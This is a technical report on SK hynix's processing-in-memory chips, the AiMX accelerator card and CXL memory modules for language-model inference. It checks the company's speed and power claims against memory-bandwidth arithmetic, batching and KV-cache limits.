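# SK hynix's processing-in-memory and CXL products for AI

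## Why SK hynix puts computation near memory

SK hynix is a South Korean maker of memory chips. It grew out of Hyundai Electronics, which entered the memory business in 1983, and took its present name in 2012 after SK Telecom bought a stake. It mainly makes DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, phones and graphics cards, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. In AI, the company is best known for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside a graphics processing unit (GPU) and feeds it data quickly. For much of the work in running a language model, a processor can calculate far faster than memory can deliver data. HBM reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so SK hynix has also developed other products to address it: memory chips that do arithmetic themselves, an accelerator card that carries many of these chips, and memory modules that plug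 into servers over a connection called Compute Express Link (CXL).

The company can afford experiments. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was 104.6 trillion won and its operating profit 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion), an 80% margin, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. SK hynix does not publish how much of that comes from HBM. Mellor (2026), in *SK Hynix IPO filing offers limited window into its business*, estimated HBM revenue of $18.6 billion for 2025, about 29% of the $64.1 billion total revenue that Fortune (2026) gives for that year. The estimate is loose because it applies a market share from early 2026 to the 2025 market. HBM may well account for less of the 2026 profits than the company's reputation suggests. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share listing, SK hynix reports that its average DRAM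 price rose by around 65% in the first quarter of 2026 while volume stayed flat, and it credits demand for server DRAM in particular. It also gives its share of the HBM market in that quarter as 56.4%. By October, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken it in HBM revenue.

### One token, one full read of the model

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and it works in two stages. The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. The second, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Both stages mostly involve multiplying the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, by vectors that represent the tokens.

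For a single user, decode multiplies a matrix of weights, A, by one vector at a time (y = Ax). This is matrix-vector multiplication, or GEMV. The processor fetches a weight, multiplies it by one number, adds the result to a running sum, and doesn't need that weight again until the next token. Prefill has a vector for every token of the prompt. Together these vectors form a second matrix, so prefill uses matrix-matrix multiplication, or GEMM (C = AB), and the processor can fetch a weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. If each weight is a 16-bit (two-byte) number, GEMV performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every two bytes it reads, or one operation per byte. GEMM on a 1,000-token prompt performs roughly 1,000 operations per byte.

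Kwon (2023), in *Cost effective LLM inference solution using SK hynix's AiM (Accelerator-in-Memory)*, calculated how long a chatbot spends reading its weights from memory. The model has 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and its weights take up 350 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can't hold them, so Kwon assumed five, each reading 3 TB/s. Together they read 15 TB/s, so one pass through the weights takes 23 milliseconds. In the example, a user's nine-word question needs one pass, while the 196-word answer is 261 tokens long and needs 261 passes, which take 6.0 seconds.

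During those six seconds, the GPUs' arithmetic circuits are almost idle. Each GPU can perform 990 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), but at one operation per byte, a 3 TB/s memory supplies enough data for only 3 TFLOPS, or 0.3% of the peak. Full use would take 330 operations per byte. The prefill stage easily exceeds that for long prompts, but the nine-word question is only about 12 tokens, so even its prefill would leave most of the GPU unused, although Kwon labels the stage computing-intensive. The calculation also overstates the GPUs' speed, since it assumes that they reach their full rated bandwidth and lose no time exchanging data.

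Newer hardware produces answers faster, but the gap between its arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth is wider. Nvidia specifies 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, its 2026 GPU, and 50,000 TFLOPS for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so GEMV performs four operations per byte, and memory bandwidth limits it to 88 TFLOPS, just under 0.2% of the peak. In 4-bit form, the 175-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 88 GB, fits on a single Rubin, and takes 4 milliseconds to read, so the same answer would need about one second instead of six. Since the 2023 example, bandwidth per GPU has risen about sevenfold and peak arithmetic about fiftyfold, though part of the second increase comes from the change to numbers with fewer bits.

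### What batching fixes, and the cache it does not

All of this assumes a batch size of 1, where the system works on one request at a time. Commercial services group requests. With 32 users in a batch, the processor fetches each weight once and applies it to 32 vectors, which turns GEMV back into a small GEMM. The table uses the same method as above to give the largest share of peak arithmetic throughput that each GPU could use on the weight matrices.

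| Batch size | 2023 GPU (16-bit) | Rubin (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 32 | 10% | 6% |
| 128 | 39% | 23% |
| 330 | 100% | 58% |
| 570 | 100% | 100% |

On these numbers, a busy data centre could avoid the problem by batching requests. Much of the case for computing in memory depends on a batch size of 1, an assumption that *Memory-Centric Computing with SK hynix's Domain-Specific Memory* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2023) states in a footnote. The assumption suits a system that serves one user, or a few who cannot wait for a batch to fill, but not a large cloud service.

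Batching has a limit of its own, however, in the KV cache. To produce a token, a model compares it with all the earlier tokens in the conversation. It would be wasteful to process those again each time, so the system stores two vectors for each of them, a key and a value, in every layer of the model. The size of this cache per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

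The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several parallel units within a layer that make the comparison, and the head size is the length of the vector it uses. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per 16-bit number, that gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 GB. A hundred such conversations need 262 GB, nearly twice the 140 GB that the model's weights take.

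The first problem with the cache is that it takes up memory. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 key-value heads each, so the formula gives 4.7 MB per token. In Kwon's example, the five GPUs hold 400 GB, of which the weights take 350 GB. The remaining 50 GB has space for about 10,600 tokens, or 38 conversations of the length in the example. A batch of 38 would use roughly a tenth of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, up from 0.3%, but full use would take 330 requests.

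The cache also uses up bandwidth, and batching does not help because each conversation has its own cache, which the processor must read in full for every new token. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads share each key-value head, so the processor performs about eight operations for each byte of cache it reads, regardless of batch size. As conversations get longer, reading the cache takes up more of each step, and even a well-batched system comes closer to the condition in the 2023 example. The argument for computing near memory is therefore weaker for the weights than SK hynix's presentations imply, and stronger for the cache, which neither talk includes in its estimate of how much memory a model needs.

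### Inside the chip, beside it, or more of it

HBM is the usual remedy: it gives the processor a wider path to its data. SK hynix's other products take three different approaches.

Processing-in-memory (PIM) puts arithmetic circuits on the memory chip, beside the stored data. A DRAM chip consists of independent storage blocks called banks, and together they can supply data much faster than the chip's pins can carry it away. In SK hynix's GDDR6-AiM, a graphics memory chip with a processing unit at every bank, the internal bandwidth is sixteen times the external. The model's weights stay on the chip, which takes in a vector and returns a much smaller set of sums. Kwon claims that this also saves energy, because moving data between memory and processor uses power. However, DRAM manufacturing processes suit storage cells better than logic, and every added circuit takes area that could have held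 data. Designers therefore keep the circuits simple and give them one job, which for AiM is general matrix-vector multiplication (GEMV). When Kwon profiled GPT-3 on an Nvidia V100 GPU, GEMV accounted for 92% of the work.

Processing near memory (PNM) puts the arithmetic in a separate chip next to the memory, such as the controller of a memory module. Designers can make this chip with an ordinary logic process and have it support a wider range of functions. But the chip receives data only as fast as the memory's pins can send it, so it loses the internal bandwidth that makes PIM attractive. It still avoids sending the data from the module to the main processor, often over a slower connection. The two terms are used loosely. In its prospectus, SK hynix defines PIM as memory that "integrates computational capabilities into memory", which is broad enough to cover both.

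The third approach adds memory without adding computation. It uses CXL, an open standard that lets processors address memory over PCI Express, the connection that servers already use for graphics cards and storage drives. A server with no free memory slots can add DRAM through CXL, and several machines can share a pool of memory. CXL doesn't speed up GEMV, because its link is much slower than HBM, but the extra capacity lets a system hold more or longer conversations, provided that it keeps the data it needs most often in faster memory. SK hynix's basic CXL module, the CMM-DDR5, only adds capacity, while the CMM-Ax also contains computing circuits and so combines CXL with PNM.

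### A memory for each job

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Kwon and colleagues showed a chart of cost per gigabyte against bandwidth, marked with the uses SK hynix intended for each type of memory. Among four standard kinds of DRAM, cost rises with bandwidth. DDR5 is for general computing, LPDDR5 for mobile devices, and GDDR6 for graphics and some AI inference (running trained models). HBM3, the fastest and most expensive, is for AI training and scientific computing. The other two products are meant to depart from this pattern. CXL memory expansion offers high capacity at low cost, though SK hynix doesn't claim that it is fast. AiM is for generative AI and is meant to provide high bandwidth at a lower price than HBM. The chart shows SK hynix's intentions more than it compares prices, and it was made when AiM existed as samples and a prototype card.

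SK hynix has changed the name of its wider strategy several times. In October 2024 its finance chief called it "the world's No 1 AI memory company" in a results announcement reposted by TechPowerUp. The company used "full stack AI memory provider" for the CES trade show in January 2025, and that November its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, replaced "provider" with "creator". *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month* (Lee, 2026) notes that the newer phrase appears on the opening page of the registration statement for the US listing. The change is partly substantive, since SK hynix writes in the prospectus that memory companies used to supply "commodity components" and that it now wants to work with customers on the design of AI systems. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent SK Group, has written of the same ambition to make Hynix a company "whose products are indispensable", in a passage quoted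 by Fortune.

PIM and CXL have a modest place in this plan. SK hynix groups its newer DRAM products under the label "AI-D". One branch, "AI-D B" (for breakthrough), covers "high density and flexible memory allocation", with CXL memory modules and LPDDR6 PIM as the two examples. LPDDR6 PIM would put computation in the low-power DRAM that phones use, so the PIM product in the company's current pitch to investors is not the GDDR6 chip it announced in 2022. Lee lists other uses for the money from the share sale, namely a new factory at Yongin for HBM and premium DRAM, a packaging plant at Cheongju, and lithography machines.

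On its October 2026 earnings call, SK hynix said the rapid growth of the KV cache was a new source of demand for NAND flash and that it was preparing products for it, including a "CMM hybrid", according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company also said on the call that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it will make through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. SK hynix makes chips like AiM on DRAM production lines too, so it would have to make them in place of memory that already has a buyer.

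## The GDDR6-AiM chip

SK hynix announced GDDR6-AiM in February 2022. According to AIwire's *SK hynix Develops PIM, Next-Gen AI Accelerator* (2022), a reprint of the press release, the company had a sample of the chip and claimed that combining it with a CPU or GPU in place of ordinary DRAM would make "certain computation" 16 times faster. The company also said the chip would reduce power consumption by 80% and run at 1.25 volts, where existing products needed 1.35. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix GDDR6-AiM to Accelerate AI by up to 16x* (2022) omitted the word "certain" and applied the 16-fold speedup to "AI processing" in general.

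### Where the factor of 16 comes from

Each die stores 4 gigabits (512 MB) in 16 banks. Beside every bank is a processing unit with 16 multipliers, a tree of adders that sums their products, and a register that keeps the running total. The unit works on BF16 numbers, a 16-bit format that covers the range of a 32-bit number with fewer significant digits. Each time the unit reads its bank it gets 32 bytes, which is 16 weights, one for each multiplier. It can do this a billion times a second (1 GHz). The peak figures for one die follow:

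- Internal bandwidth: 16 banks × 32 bytes × 1 GHz = 512 GB/s
- External bandwidth: 16 data pins × 16 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 32 GB/s
- Arithmetic: 16 banks × 16 multipliers × 2 operations × 1 GHz = 512 billion operations per second (GFLOPS)

A package contains two dies, so it holds 1 GB and all three figures double. The figure of 16 in the press release matches the ratio of 512 to 32. It is best understood as an upper limit for GEMV and is a poor guide to the performance of a whole AI system.

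At peak, the die performs one operation for every byte it reads, which is what GEMV needs with 16-bit weights. A single user's request can therefore use all of the chip's arithmetic, but the chip gains nothing from batching. For 16 users it must read the weights 16 times, whereas an ordinary processor with the same memory reads them once, so at a batch size of 16 the chip loses its advantage on the weights. The KV cache has a similar problem in newer models. With the shared heads of Llama 3 70B, the chip would have to read the cache eight times, and its sixteenfold lead would shrink to twofold. *SK hynix AI-Specific Computing Memory Solution* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists matrix-matrix multiplication for batches and shared heads among the options for future versions.

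The power claim is harder to trace because the press release gives no workload for it. Power rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so the drop from 1.35 to 1.25 volts would save about 14%. Most of the claimed 80% saving must come from moving less data. *PIM Is All You Need* (Gu, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) simulated a large system built from chips of this kind and assumed that computing in all banks draws three times the current of an ordinary continuous read. Three times the current for sixteen times the data is 19% of the energy per byte, close to the 20% implied by SK hynix's claim. If that is the basis of the claim, the saving applies to the memory chip while it computes, and a whole server would save less.

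### One matrix-vector product, command by command

An ordinary DRAM chip obeys a few commands, mainly to open a row of cells, read or write part of it, and close it again. SK hynix added commands that act on many banks together. Kwon, Kornijcuk and colleagues, in *System Architecture and Software Stack for GDDR6-AiM*, a poster from the 2022 Hot Chips conference, list them. A multiplication on one die goes as follows:

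1. The memory controller writes up to 1,024 elements of the vector into the global buffer, a 2 KB store that all 16 processing units share. It also writes a starting value into each unit's result register.
2. One command opens a row in all 16 banks. Each row holds 2 KB, or 1,024 weights, taken from one row of the matrix. Opening 16 rows together draws a burst of current, and the chip has reservoir capacitors to supply it.
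3. The controller issues 64 multiply-accumulate commands. On each one, every bank supplies 16 weights, the buffer sends the matching 16 vector elements to all the units, and each unit multiplies the pairs and adds the products to its total.
4. The controller reads the result registers. The units have worked through 32 KB of weights, and only 16 sums leave the chip.

Neural networks usually pass such sums through an activation function, a simple nonlinear curve such as GELU. The chip can apply this function using a table of the curve's values stored in its DRAM rows. It looks up the entries nearest to each sum and interpolates linearly between them. This works for any function that fits in a table, with some loss of accuracy.

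When a matrix has more than 1,024 columns, one pass produces only partial sums, which the controller must complete before it applies the activation function. It can do so by writing them back as the starting values for the next pass.

### A 4096 × 4096 matrix

Real weight matrices spread over many dies. In their 2023 talk, Kwon and colleagues used the example of a matrix of about 4096 × 4096 on 16 dies, each with its own memory channel. Together the dies have 256 banks, so one pass handles 256 matrix rows of 1,024 weights each. They call this block a tile. The matrix is 4 tiles wide and 16 tiles high, which makes 64 tiles. Each tile takes 64 multiply-accumulate commands at one nanosecond apiece:

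64 tiles × 64 commands × 1 ns = 4.1 microseconds

The matrix occupies 33.6 MB in BF16. A processor would take about 66 microseconds to fetch it through the pins of the same 16 dies, which have a total bandwidth of 512 GB/s.

The 4.1 microseconds exclude the time to open and close rows. Gu and colleagues' simulation allows 18 nanoseconds to open a row before the first read and 16 to close it. With those delays, a tile takes 98 nanoseconds instead of 64, the whole product takes 6.3 microseconds, and the advantage falls from sixteenfold to about tenfold. An ordinary controller can hide much of this delay by opening a row in one bank while it reads from another, but AiM can't because it uses every bank at once.

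Loading the vector also takes time, 64 nanoseconds per 1,024 elements at full pin speed. If the controller keeps each piece of the vector in the buffer until all 16 tiles that need it have finished, it loads only four pieces but has to move partial sums in and out. If it instead completes one row of tiles at a time, the partial sums stay in their registers, but it has to reload the buffer for every tile, which adds 4.1 microseconds, as much as the arithmetic itself. Kwon and colleagues note that the better order depends on the matrix's size and shape.

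Finally, DRAM cells leak charge, so the chip must stop regularly to refresh them. The 2023 talk proposes refreshing them while cards exchange data, when the banks are idle. Even so, its model of a card with 16 packages approaches only 6 TB/s, compared with 16 TB/s based on the peak figures.

### The 2022 test

For the 2022 poster, Kwon and colleagues tested two AiM packages with an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, as the controller. The pins ran at 2 Gb/s, an eighth of their rated speed. The researchers compared this system with an Intel Xeon Gold 6230 server processor and four channels of DDR4 memory. The Xeon had 102.4 GB/s of memory bandwidth, while the two AiM packages had 16 GB/s through their pins. The AiM system was still 6.73 times faster at generating text with a 13-billion-parameter configuration of GPT-3.

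The other two figures on the chart are projections from the team's performance model. It predicts a 16.64-fold gain with the pins at full speed and the chips attached directly to the memory channels, and an 18.05-fold gain if the system also avoids unnecessary PCI Express transfers. The model had matched measurements to within 5%, but the comparison on the poster covers only small matrices, up to 1600 × 1600, at the slow pin speed.

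An eightfold increase in pin speed thus raises the predicted gain only about 2.5 times, probably because some of the work stays on the CPU. Kwon and colleagues assign 96% of the workload to AiM and leave 4%, including attention and normalization, to the CPU. If those are shares of the running time, the 4% limits any speed-up to 25 times and accounts for most of the running time in the best projection. Attention is also the part that reads the KV cache, which is the strongest case for computing near memory, but the 2022 system left it on the CPU. SK hynix later moved attention onto the chips.

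The comparison also favours AiM because the Xeon used 32-bit numbers and AiM used 16-bit ones, so the Xeon had to read twice as many bytes for each weight. When memory bandwidth is the limit, this could account for a factor of about two, which would reduce the measured gain to 3.4 and the projections to 8 or 9. The model was also too large for the two packages, which hold 2 GB, since 13 billion parameters take up 26 GB at 16 bits. The team may have timed a few layers and scaled up the result, or reloaded weights during the run, but the poster has no explanation. The test is good evidence that the chip works and that its internal bandwidth is usable, but it is weak evidence of how much faster a customer's system would run, especially since the customer would probably have compared AiM with a GPU.

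### A chip that needs its own controller

AiM uses the GDDR6 interface and can store and return data like any other memory, but a standard controller, such as the one inside a graphics card, cannot issue its new commands. Using AiM therefore takes more than swapping out the DRAM, although the press release's phrase "instead of a typical DRAM" suggests a simple swap. The 2022 design adds an engine for the new commands to a normal GDDR6 controller. The controller may reorder ordinary reads and writes to save time, but it must carry out AiM commands in order and fit refreshes around both.

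Software also has to change, because the weights must be in the right banks before the computation starts. SK hynix wrote a library that rearranges each matrix and connects to PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. A single instruction from this library expands into 64 multiply-accumulate commands near the memory, which reduces the host processor's work. Programmers may hardly notice these changes, but a GPU maker would have to redesign its memory controller for a chip that only one company supplies. SK hynix avoided this problem by building its own accelerator card with its own controllers.

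### Storage given up for arithmetic

The main objection to the chip is that its processing units take up space that could hold more memory. Gu and colleagues put AiM's density at 75% of ordinary GDDR6, so the same silicon without the processing units would store a third more. The lost capacity matters most for large language models. It is also relevant to SK hynix's argument that AiM offers high bandwidth more cheaply than HBM. In their cost estimate, Gu and colleagues assumed that PIM memory costs ten times as much as standard DRAM modules. Most of that difference would have to come from something other than lost density, perhaps low production volume.

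In September 2026, Euicheol Lim, the SK hynix vice president in charge of the technology, told the AI Infra Summit in California that the company could make the memory and the logic as separate dies and join them face to face (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, '연산하는 메모리'로 AI 병목 푼다…"S램보다 용량 300배*). The method, hybrid bonding, joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder bumps, so it allows far more connections in the same area. The company could then make each die with the manufacturing process that suits it. This would strictly be processing near memory rather than in it, but with enough vertical connections it might keep most of the internal bandwidth.

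Lim also said that PIM stores about 300 times as much data as SRAM in the same area. SRAM is the fast memory built into processors, and some inference chips rely on it heavily. The comparison may help SK hynix's case against those chips, but it doesn't address the density objection, which is about ordinary DRAM.

Kim and colleagues had already listed hybrid bonding as an option for AiM in 2024. Heat is a problem with this approach. In August 2026, another SK hynix vice president, Joo Young-pyo, discussed plans to stack memory directly on GPUs and warned that heat from the logic goes straight into the memory above it (최 (2026), in *[현장] "에이전트 AI 시대, 메모리가 성능 가른다"…SK하이닉스 '3D 적층' 해법 제시*). Simple multipliers should run much cooler than a GPU, so a bonded AiM might avoid the worst of this.

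### Computing in HBM

Chiang (2026), in *SK Hynix questions PIM as thermal, packaging limits constrain HBM*, reported in late August that SK hynix had doubts about putting the same circuits into HBM, the obvious next step, and was giving priority to the connections between chips, while Samsung treated PIM as its core solution.

Within about a week, SK hynix was promoting computation in HBM after all, though in a different place. At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show, Kim Ho-sik, who heads its memory systems research, proposed adding computing functions to the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which handles traffic between the DRAM layers and the GPU. Financial News' *‘Computing memory’ gains traction amid AI bottlenecks* (2026) gives the company's estimate that this could improve language model inference by up to 5.15 times.

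The two positions are compatible. From HBM4 onwards, manufacturers make the base die on a logic process, so arithmetic there doesn't reduce storage capacity, and the DRAM layers above can stay unchanged. But it has less bandwidth available, because the base die receives only what the stack's vertical wiring can carry, whereas an AiM chip reads from every bank at once.

### Phone memory, and Samsung's lead

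SK hynix's planned successor to the GDDR6 chip uses LPDDR phone memory. Phones suit PIM well because each serves one person, so there is rarely a batch of requests that can share the same weights. Kim and colleagues gave the expected specification of this LPDDR-AiM in 2024. The last line of the table shows each die's capacity divided by its internal bandwidth.

| Per die | GDDR6-AiM | LPDDR-AiM (expected) |
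|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.5 GB | 1–2 GB |
| External bandwidth | 32 GB/s | 19.2 GB/s |
| Internal bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 153.6 GB/s |
| Number format | 16-bit | 4- or 8-bit |
| Time to read the whole die | 1 ms | 6.5–13 ms |

The new design trades speed for capacity. Its internal bandwidth is eight times its external bandwidth, compared with sixteen times for GDDR6-AiM, but a package could hold up to 16 GB and an accelerator card up to 256 GB. SK hynix also wanted the chip to replace a phone's main memory, so it planned to leave the existing LPDDR commands unchanged and speed up switching between storage and computation. Phone makers would still need a modified processor.

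Samsung has got further with the same idea. In August 2026 it presented test results for its LPDDR5X-PIM on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개* that output was three times as fast as with ordinary LPDDR5X, rising from 27 to 81.3 tokens per second, while total time fell from 12.3 to 5.4 seconds, only a 2.3-fold gain. Both figures fit a test that generated about 280 tokens and included two seconds of other work, such as reading the prompt, that the memory did not speed up.

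Samsung's chip comes in the same 561-ball package as normal LPDDR5X. Samsung says it works without a separate memory controller, which would remove the biggest practical obstacle that GDDR6-AiM faces. The company aims to start mass production by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Financial News. The standards body JEDEC is working on a common specification for PIM in LPDDR6, which would let processor makers add support once and buy from several suppliers.

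### No sign of a sale

GDDR6-AiM has apparently never gone on general sale. SK hynix called it a sample in 2022 and a "product sample" in 2023, and has offered test boards and a software kit to universities and potential partners. SK hynix (2025) demonstrated accelerator cards that use the chip in September 2025, but did not announce a customer or a release date. In a press release for the CES trade show in January 2026, carried by Design & Reuse, the company still described the card as a "prototype".

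The 2022 announcement also included a plan to combine the chip with processors from Sapeon, an AI chip company that had recently split off from SK Telecom. Sapeon's chief executive, Ryu Soo-jung, spoke of maximizing efficiency in "data calculation, costs, and energy use". No joint product seems to have followed.

Ahn Hyun, who led the chip's development in 2022, is now SK hynix's chief development officer. In a keynote on 14 October 2026, he presented DRAM stacked on processors, high-bandwidth flash and custom HBM as the next steps for AI memory. The account of the keynote by 권 (2026), in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결*, does not mention PIM. Eight days after the keynote, however, one of the company's HBM marketing managers named PIM as a strong candidate to follow HBM, according to 박 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 포스트 HBM은?*.

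## The AiMX accelerator card

SK hynix first demonstrated AiMX, its accelerator card built with AiM chips, in September 2023. The prototype is the size of an Nvidia A100 card and fits the same server slots. It carries 16 GDDR6-AiM packages with 16 GB of memory in total. Two FPGAs each control eight of the packages. Cards can exchange data over their own cables without going through the server.

Using FPGAs saved SK hynix from designing a controller chip, but it made the card slow. The FPGAs drive the memory pins at 2.67 Gb/s, a sixth of the rated speed, so the card's external bandwidth is 170 GB/s instead of 1 TB/s. The processing units are synchronized to the memory clock, so peak internal bandwidth falls in proportion, from 16 TB/s to about 2.7 TB/s.

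### Prefill on GPUs, decode on AiMX

In the 2023 design, GPUs handle prefill and AiMX cards handle decode. Kwon describes a further split within the card: the AiM chips do only matrix-vector multiplication, while the hub does the smaller and more varied operations. Each layer of the model takes five steps:

1. The chips multiply the current token's vector by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value.
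2. The chips add the key and value to the KV cache and multiply the query by all the stored keys, which gives a score for each token so far.
3. The hub applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The chips use these weights to compute a weighted sum of the stored values.
5. The chips multiply the result by the layer's remaining weight matrices. Between multiplications, the hub does additions and normalization, which rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a steady range.

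This arrangement needs a lot of memory because it stores the full weights twice, once across the GPUs and once across the cards. The 175-billion-parameter model in Kwon's example would need 22 of the 16 GB cards in addition to its five GPUs. The cards also have to exchange results when a model spans several of them. Kwon and colleagues cut these exchanges from four per layer to two by splitting one weight matrix by rows and the next by columns, so that each card can use its own results in its next multiplication.

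### Measured speed and modelled speed

At the first demonstration, SK hynix ran OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Unveils First Prototype of Generative AI Accelerator Card 'AiMX'* (2023) repeats the company's claim that the system responded more than 10 times faster than a GPU system and used a fifth of the power. The article does not specify the GPU, the number of AiMX cards or the batch size.

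The claim is hard to reconcile with the memory bandwidth of an A100. The model's weights take up 26 GB, so an A100 reading 2 TB/s could produce at most 77 tokens per second. Ten times that rate would require 20 TB/s, the combined peak bandwidth of about eight prototype cards, although two cards are enough to hold the model. Either SK hynix used many more cards than it needed to hold the model, or the GPU system ran far below an A100's limit, or the figure was partly a projection.

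Kwon and colleagues presented a better-documented comparison at Hot Chips in August 2023. They compared one AiMX card with an A100 at a batch size of 1, on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Their chart has separate bars for the prototype and for a card at full speed, but the full-speed result comes from a performance model checked against the slow prototype. The earlier figure of about 6 TB/s in use, six times the peak of ordinary GDDR6, comes from the same model. Kwon calls this figure a minimum, so bandwidth may be higher with larger matrices.

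Some later writers have mistaken the projection for a measurement. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) credits the AiMX prototype with about 330 tokens per second on OPT-6.7B. That model takes up 13.4 GB, so that speed would require 4.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The prototype peaks at 2.7 TB/s, which allows about 200 tokens per second. The 330 figure is almost certainly the modelled one, since the scale of the single-card chart from Hot Chips runs to 350. An A100 could reach about 150 tokens per second at its full bandwidth, so even the modelled speed is only about twice that of a well-run A100.

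GPU memory bandwidth has also increased since then. A full-speed card at 6 TB/s would have three times the bandwidth of an A100 but about a quarter of the 22 TB/s that Nvidia specifies for Rubin.

### From decode to attention alone

All of these comparisons assume one request at a time, and batching removes AiM's advantage on the fully connected layers, which multiply vectors by the model's weights. SK hynix acknowledged this in 2024, when Kim and colleagues showed that these layers change from memory-bound to compute-bound as the batch grows, while attention remains GEMV and takes a growing share of the time.

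They responded by dividing the work differently, an approach often called attention offloading. When the batch size is above 1, the GPU handles the fully connected layers and AiMX handles only attention. The cards no longer need a copy of the weights, so they can use all their memory for the cache. But the GPU and the cards have to exchange data in every layer. For Llama 3 70B, they exchange about 2.9 MB per token for each request, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds over the prototype's PCI Express link. This is tolerable for a dozen requests.

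SK hynix also doubled the card to 32 packages and 32 GB, with chips on both sides of the board. The FPGAs had no spare pins, so pairs of packages share a connection and the external bandwidth stays at 170 GB/s. Kim and colleagues compared this card with an H100 on OPT-30B, but they estimated the AiMX results with an in-house model because the new cards were not yet working. OPT, which dates from 2022, also suits AiM unusually well because it gives every query head its own key-value head, which most newer models do not.

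### Whole keys, scattered values

Each AiM processing unit adds up products only from its own bank, so where the keys and values are stored determines whether the chip can compute attention efficiently.

The score for an earlier token is the dot product of the query and that token's key, taken over all 128 elements. Kim and colleagues therefore store each new key entirely in one bank. Different tokens' keys are in different banks, so the 16 units on a die can score 16 tokens at once.

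Values need the opposite layout. Each of the output's 128 elements is a weighted sum of the corresponding elements of all the stored values. Each sum runs across tokens, so a bank must hold the same element for every token. The hub therefore spreads each new value over all the banks, which on a single die means eight elements in each. Kwon and colleagues added an instruction for this that writes part of a block of memory without overwriting the rest of the block.

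This layout works, but short vectors waste much of the chip's speed. A unit can carry out 64 multiply-accumulate commands on a large weight matrix before the hub has to read its result, but only eight on a 128-element key. Kim and colleagues expected design changes in AiM's LPDDR successor to raise utilization 4.5-fold for attention, compared with 1.5-fold for the fully connected layers. This implies the existing design uses at most 22% of its peak on attention, the only task SK hynix now runs on it in batched systems.

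### Llama 3 70B on four cards

SK hynix first showed the 32 GB card in public in September 2024, using it to run Llama 3 70B with batched requests (SK hynix, 2024). At the AI Infra Summit in September 2025, the company demonstrated a Supermicro server with two H100 GPUs and four AiMX cards (SK hynix, 2025). The server ran vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, so customers could keep their existing software. The company said the system could handle more users and longer prompts than GPUs alone. A month later, it used the same combination of cards and GPUs to run a Llama 3 chatbot for several users at once (SK hynix, 2025). SK hynix gave no throughput figures in its accounts of these events.

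The capacity claim is sound. After storing the weights of Llama 3 70B, two H100s have 20 GB left, enough to cache seven 8,192-token conversations at 2.7 GB each. One 32 GB AiMX card holds about a dozen, and four hold 47. Very long contexts are still a problem because Patel and Singh put the cache for 128K tokens at 42.9 GB, more than one card can hold.

The speed claim is weaker because, with Llama 3 70B's shared heads, AiM has to read the cache eight times and a GPU only once. SK hynix is right that memory limits attention on a GPU. In profiling reported in *AMMA* (2026), an H100 running attention for Qwen3-235B at a batch size of 1 used over 90% of its memory bandwidth and under 5% of its arithmetic capacity. But the GPU is hard to beat because it already uses so much of its bandwidth. In Qwen3-235B, 16 query heads share each key-value head, so AiM would have to read the cache 16 times,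 which would cancel its sixteenfold advantage.

The table gives best-case estimates for each system with conversations of 8,192 tokens, assuming that every chip reads at its peak rate, all 32 packages on a card can work at once, and transfers take no time.

| System | Conversations | Time per token | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 H100s | 7 | 24 ms | 300 |
| 2 H100s + 4 AiMX (prototype speed) | 47 | 67 ms | 700 |
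| 2 H100s + 4 AiMX (full speed) | 47 | 29 ms | 1,640 |
| 4 H100s | 67 | 24 ms | 2,800 |

AiMX cards help a server that has run out of memory for its cache, even at prototype speed. Four full-speed cards add about half as much throughput as two more H100s would. To match the H100s on throughput per dollar, the four cards together would have to cost no more than one H100, which Patel and Singh price at $25,000 to $30,000. SK hynix has not published a price for AiMX.

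Repeated reading also cancels the energy saving. Gu and colleagues estimate that an AiM-style chip uses 0.6 picojoules for each bit it reads and multiplies, while a GPU uses 3.97 picojoules to read a bit from HBM2. Reading and multiplying the same bit eight times therefore takes 4.8 picojoules, more than the GPU uses to read it once. For models with shared heads, AiM needs the matrix-matrix support that Kim and colleagues listed as an option for future chips.

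### Losses on long contexts

Long conversations should favour AiMX because they make attention a larger share of the work. *LoL-PIM* (Koo, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulating systems of AiMX-style modules with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, and found that the systems used only 13% to 15% of their peak capacity. The team included SK hynix engineers and checked its simulator against the company's own software.

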